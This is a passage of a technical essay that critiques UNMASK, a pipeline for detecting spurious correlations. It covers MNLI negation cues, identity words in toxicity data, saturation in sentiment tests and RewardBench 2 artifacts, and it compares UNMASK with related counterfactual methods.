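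| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | yes | no |
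| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | no | no |

In the last three rows, the first group of words is in the premise and the second in the hypothesis. (The odds ratio of 2.86 that the paper's introduction gives for "never" appears to belong to the whole list of negation words.)

Nine out of ten overstates the result, because the ten patterns are versions of about three cues. Three measure word overlap, six involve negation or absolute words, and one compares lengths. The patterns also occur in the same examples, and UNMASK by default removes all the patterns for a label at once. In one example, about temples in Nepal, it removes four contradiction patterns and attributes the same change in probability to each. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shift is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

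That edit also leaves a negation in place, since in the new hypothesis temples "cannot" use the pagoda form. The code reports that the negation is gone because "cannot" isn't among the 21 negation words. A model that relies on negation in general might not react to such an edit.

### The odds ratio of 10.01

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row of the table as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the feature. They are right, as the results for models trained on Quora's question pairs showed, but the row is a poor example.

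The odds ratio comes from the 30% of examples used for replication, which include about 500 contradictions. The pattern occurs in 1.0% of those, and 83% of the examples with it are contradictions, so about six examples have the pattern and five of them are contradictions. The probability of getting at least five contradictions in six examples by chance alone is 13/729, or 0.018, so there probably is an association. But a 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from just over 1 to more than 80.

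The evidence that models don't use the pattern is weaker still. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed. The pattern didn't pass because the sample had only 27 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, yet they think the result fits non-use better than a missed effect. Their figure matches a threshold of 5%, and at the pipeline's threshold of 1% the chance is only about 15%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 120 pairs. Since a line of code can find the pattern, they could have searched the other 99% of MNLI for more examples.

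### How much of the drop the edits explain

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, and 94 still had the right label. On MNLI, 45 out of 50 did. The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", and none would count as failures under a lenient standard. But if 10% of edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect model that was sure of every answer and relied on no cue would still show an average drop of 10 points, which is about the size of most drops in the table.

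Rewording may also lower a model's confidence by itself. BERT has already learned to label the originals, which are training examples, but it hasn't seen the edited versions. For the overlap patterns, the edits probably also make the task harder, because GPT-4o has to paraphrase the hypothesis until it shares at most a few words with the premise. A control edit that rewords a pair just as heavily while leaving the pattern in place would measure these effects, but UNMASK's protocol doesn't include one.

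RoBERTa's results fill some of this gap because it was tested on the same edits. When GPT-4o removed "no" or "none" from hypotheses whose premise contained a word like "is", BERT's probability fell by 6.8 points and RoBERTa's hardly changed. If the edits had made the labels wrong, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen too. This comparison is the best evidence in the MNLI results that BERT relied on something the edits removed. RoBERTa's results for the other two patterns that only BERT "exploited" are less clear, because its probability fell slightly and there were only 47 and 75 pairs.

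Retraining offers a separate check. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with less weight on examples whose labels a simple model could predict from the patterns. Accuracy on HANS, the test set where hypotheses reuse the premise's words, rose from 52.4% to 63.8%. But using the ten highest-PMI words instead of the patterns raised it to 60.5% in a single run, even though those words can't express overlap. The gain is therefore weak evidence about the overlap patterns in particular.

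A smaller Δp after retraining doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced data reduced the average shift by 62% but gave no real improvement on HANS. The method above reduced the shift by less, 52%. Any change that makes a model less confident will shrink the shift, even if the model still uses the cue.

### Toxic comments and identity words

The pipeline's clearest success is on a dataset of reader comments from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks. Each comment is labeled toxic or non-toxic and marked for which, if any, of eight identities it mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A model may learn to treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains the usual measure, worst-group accuracy. Splitting the comments that mention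 each identity into toxic and non-toxic ones gives 16 groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any of them.

UNMASK didn't use the identity records, but six of its ten patterns contain identity words, and together they cover all eight identities except male and female. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and included none of the identities. This is partly because a top-ten list is short. "Idiot" is a stronger sign of toxicity than the name of a religion, so identity words might appear further down.

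Removing the patterns lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points, far more than the drops on MNLI. But these edits removed several patterns at once, so a drop attributed to an identity word could be due to an insult removed with it. In a stricter test, GPT-4o removed one pattern and kept the others, and nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. The reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept the right label. However, an edited comment can remain toxic but become much milder, and a good model should then be less sure that it is toxic.

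To repair the model, Ravuru and Srivastava used a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only the last layer on a smaller dataset in which every group is equally common. People normally have to label the groups. UNMASK's code sorts the comments instead, by whether they have a pattern and whether they are toxic. The table compares sources of patterns for BERT:

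| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| High-PMI words that pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's proposals, untested | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

Earlier work with hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%, so the automatic groups appear to be about as good. The edits contributed little to this result. Using only the nine patterns that passed the stricter test gave the 71.8%, and using all ten gave 70.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds.

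The improvement also doesn't show that BERT stopped treating identities as toxic. A model with that bias should do worst on harmless comments that mention an identity, but the ordinary model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, which it was failing to flag. Balancing the groups also makes toxic and non-toxic comments equally common, which could help just by making the model more likely to answer "toxic". Even using the insults from the PMI list raised worst-group accuracy by almost six points.

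### Sentiment words that nobody can catch a model using

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two film-review datasets, IMDB and SST-2. Using the statistics, they found words such as "superb", "excellent" and "worst", with average odds ratios of 5.1 on IMDB and 4.9 on SST-2. Eight IMDB patterns and five SST-2 patterns had enough examples for the edits, and BERT "exploited" none of these patterns. The average drop was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

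The paper gives two interpretations of this result. The first is that reviewers express the label through sentiment words, so these words aren't spurious in the way that negation is in MNLI. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the result, because a good model should use words that are real evidence, and a test for use should detect it. The second is that the models "have learned to ignore" these correlations, but the edits can't support that conclusion.

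The reason is that GPT-4o had to keep each review's sentiment. If it removes "superb" from a favourable review, the new version must still be favourable, but its instructions forbid simply swapping in a synonym. SST-2 reviews average only 19 words or word fragments, so the new version will often need another favourable phrase. IMDB reviews average 231, and the remaining text usually contains plenty of praise already.

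A small example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a classifier does nothing except count favourable words. Each adds 2 to a score s, and the probability of "positive" is σ(s). Now delete one word:

| Favourable words before | Probability before | Probability after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.995% | 99.97% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 |

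This classifier would pass UNMASK for any review with three or more favourable words, even though it uses only favourable words. If GPT-4o replaced each favourable word it removed with another, the classifier would pass for every review.

This problem is called saturation. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate it with a tiny network whose output is the same whether one or both of its two inputs are on. When both are on, switching off either one leaves the output unchanged, even though the network depends on both. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* points out that removing a word shows only whether it is necessary, not whether it is enough to produce an answer.

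Two other results in the paper suggest that BERT does use these words. The eight IMDB patterns had passed the earlier screen, so BERT leaned towards a word's usual label even in reviews where that label was wrong. Such reviews are often mixed, which could also explain the mistakes. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the patterns from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They caution that this erases sentiment in general, which is probably true, since the same method also lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points.

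So the sentiment result shows that BERT doesn't need any particular favourable word when the rest of the review is favourable, but it may still use those words. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of probability would help, because in the example above every deletion lowers the log-odds by exactly 2. A more direct test would add "superb" to unfavourable reviews, as in "even the superb costumes can't save it", and check whether the prediction changes.

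For toxicity, by contrast, UNMASK lists the insults as a spurious pattern that BERT exploits, with the largest drop of all, even though "idiot" is to a toxic comment roughly what "superb" is to a favourable review. The pipeline has no step for deciding whether a word is part of the task, so a person still has to make that judgement, as Eisenstein argued.

### Preference data without a model

Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the statistical half of UNMASK on RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets, and most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones. They used no reward model in this analysis, so the results describe only the benchmark.

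The largest odds ratio, 161, is for refusals of requests that involve personal information, in the safety subset. Malik and colleagues built that subset by pairing one refusal with three answers that comply, so refusing is the right answer there, and the correlation isn't a shortcut in any useful sense.

In the Focus subset, answers that are longer than 300 words (odds ratio 6.4) or have many bullet points are more likely to be wrong. This looks like a real artifact. Malik and colleagues produced the wrong answers in Focus by having a language model rewrite the prompts slightly, and the rewritten prompts may have led to longer answers. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the pattern as a known bias of reward models, but the known bias is the opposite. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred structured answers, which would lower their scores on Focus.

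UNMASK found no patterns among 95 candidates in the subset on following precise instructions. The subset's good design may explain this, since all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Ravuru and Srivastava rightly add that the subset could still contain cues their code can't express.

### What counting first leaves out

Starting with statistics saves money, but a pattern that fails the statistical tests is never tested with edits. The pipeline would miss the link between "male" and "old" that the face classifier inherited from its first dataset, because the odds ratio in its second dataset was exactly 1. It would also miss weak correlations such as "man is" in SNLI, which has a z-statistic of 13 but an odds ratio of only about 1.14, below UNMASK's minimum of 1.5.

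It is less clear whether the pipeline would catch combinations of words. Each of the code words that Feng and colleagues planted has an odds ratio of 1, so it would fail the statistical test on its own. A line of code can check for two words at once, and a pair of code words would pass easily. But GPT-4o would have to guess that the pairing matters, because it makes its proposals without seeing any labels.

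The statistical filter could be looser. Edits for ten MNLI patterns cost about $7, so testing all 172 would cost roughly $120. Comparing the patterns that pass the filter with those that don't would show how often it discards a pattern the model uses.

### Editing without counting

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual tests, without training-data statistics, on language models that decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 inputs and proposes concepts that might affect the decision, such as a formal tone. For each concept, it writes two versions of an application, one with the concept added and one with it removed. The test compares how many decisions change from rejection to approval with how many change the other way. This works for commercial models whose training data outsiders can't examine.

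Two Gemma models, for example, approved 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more loan applications when the tone was formal. Arcuschin and colleagues look only for influences that a model rarely mentions in its written reasoning, so their results don't cover everything that affects the decisions. When they gave a model secret biases through its instructions, their method found 34 of the 40.

They are stricter than Ravuru and Srivastava about edits that change too much. They had a language model review the edited applications, which eliminated 42% of the proposed concepts. If edits to fairly uniform application forms go wrong that often, UNMASK's edits probably contain some unnoticed changes too, since it checks them only for the pattern and the label. In both methods, opposite effects can also cancel out.

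*RewardExplainer* (2026) finds candidate spurious cues in a reward model by comparing answers that the model scores high with answers it scores low, then checks the candidates with counterfactual edits. The first stage examines the model's own scores instead of the training labels, so it could find a cue that the model inherited from earlier training.

### Counterexamples already in the data

Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, start from examples that the model finds difficult. They define a data-constrained counterfactual as an existing example that meets two conditions:

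- The training set contains similar examples with a different label.
- During training, the model's confidence in the right label stayed low or fluctuated.

Two examples count as similar if a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI represents them in nearly the same way. Many examples that stay difficult have wrong labels, so Chan and colleagues keep only those whose label at least 75% of the annotators agreed on. A person then compares each remaining example with its neighbours in a visual dashboard and tries to work out what misled the model.

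In one case, the premise is that most people in a group have backpacks, and the hypothesis is that they are moving toward something that "requires" a backpack. The right label is neutral, but the model predicts entailment. Chan and colleagues suspect that the model labels any two sentences with closely related meanings as entailment. This pattern would be hard to find with UNMASK, because no simple line of code can tell whether two meanings are related.

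These examples are only loosely "counterfactual", because nobody has edited them. Two similar examples can differ in many ways, so a mistake on one only suggests a cause. In another case, the premise mentions a wrestler and his competitor, and the model wrongly infers that two men are wrestling. Chan and colleagues think it may associate wrestling with men, but the word "his" could also have caused the mistake. Replacing "his" with "the" in the premise, and then "men" with "women" in the hypothesis, would help separate the two explanations.
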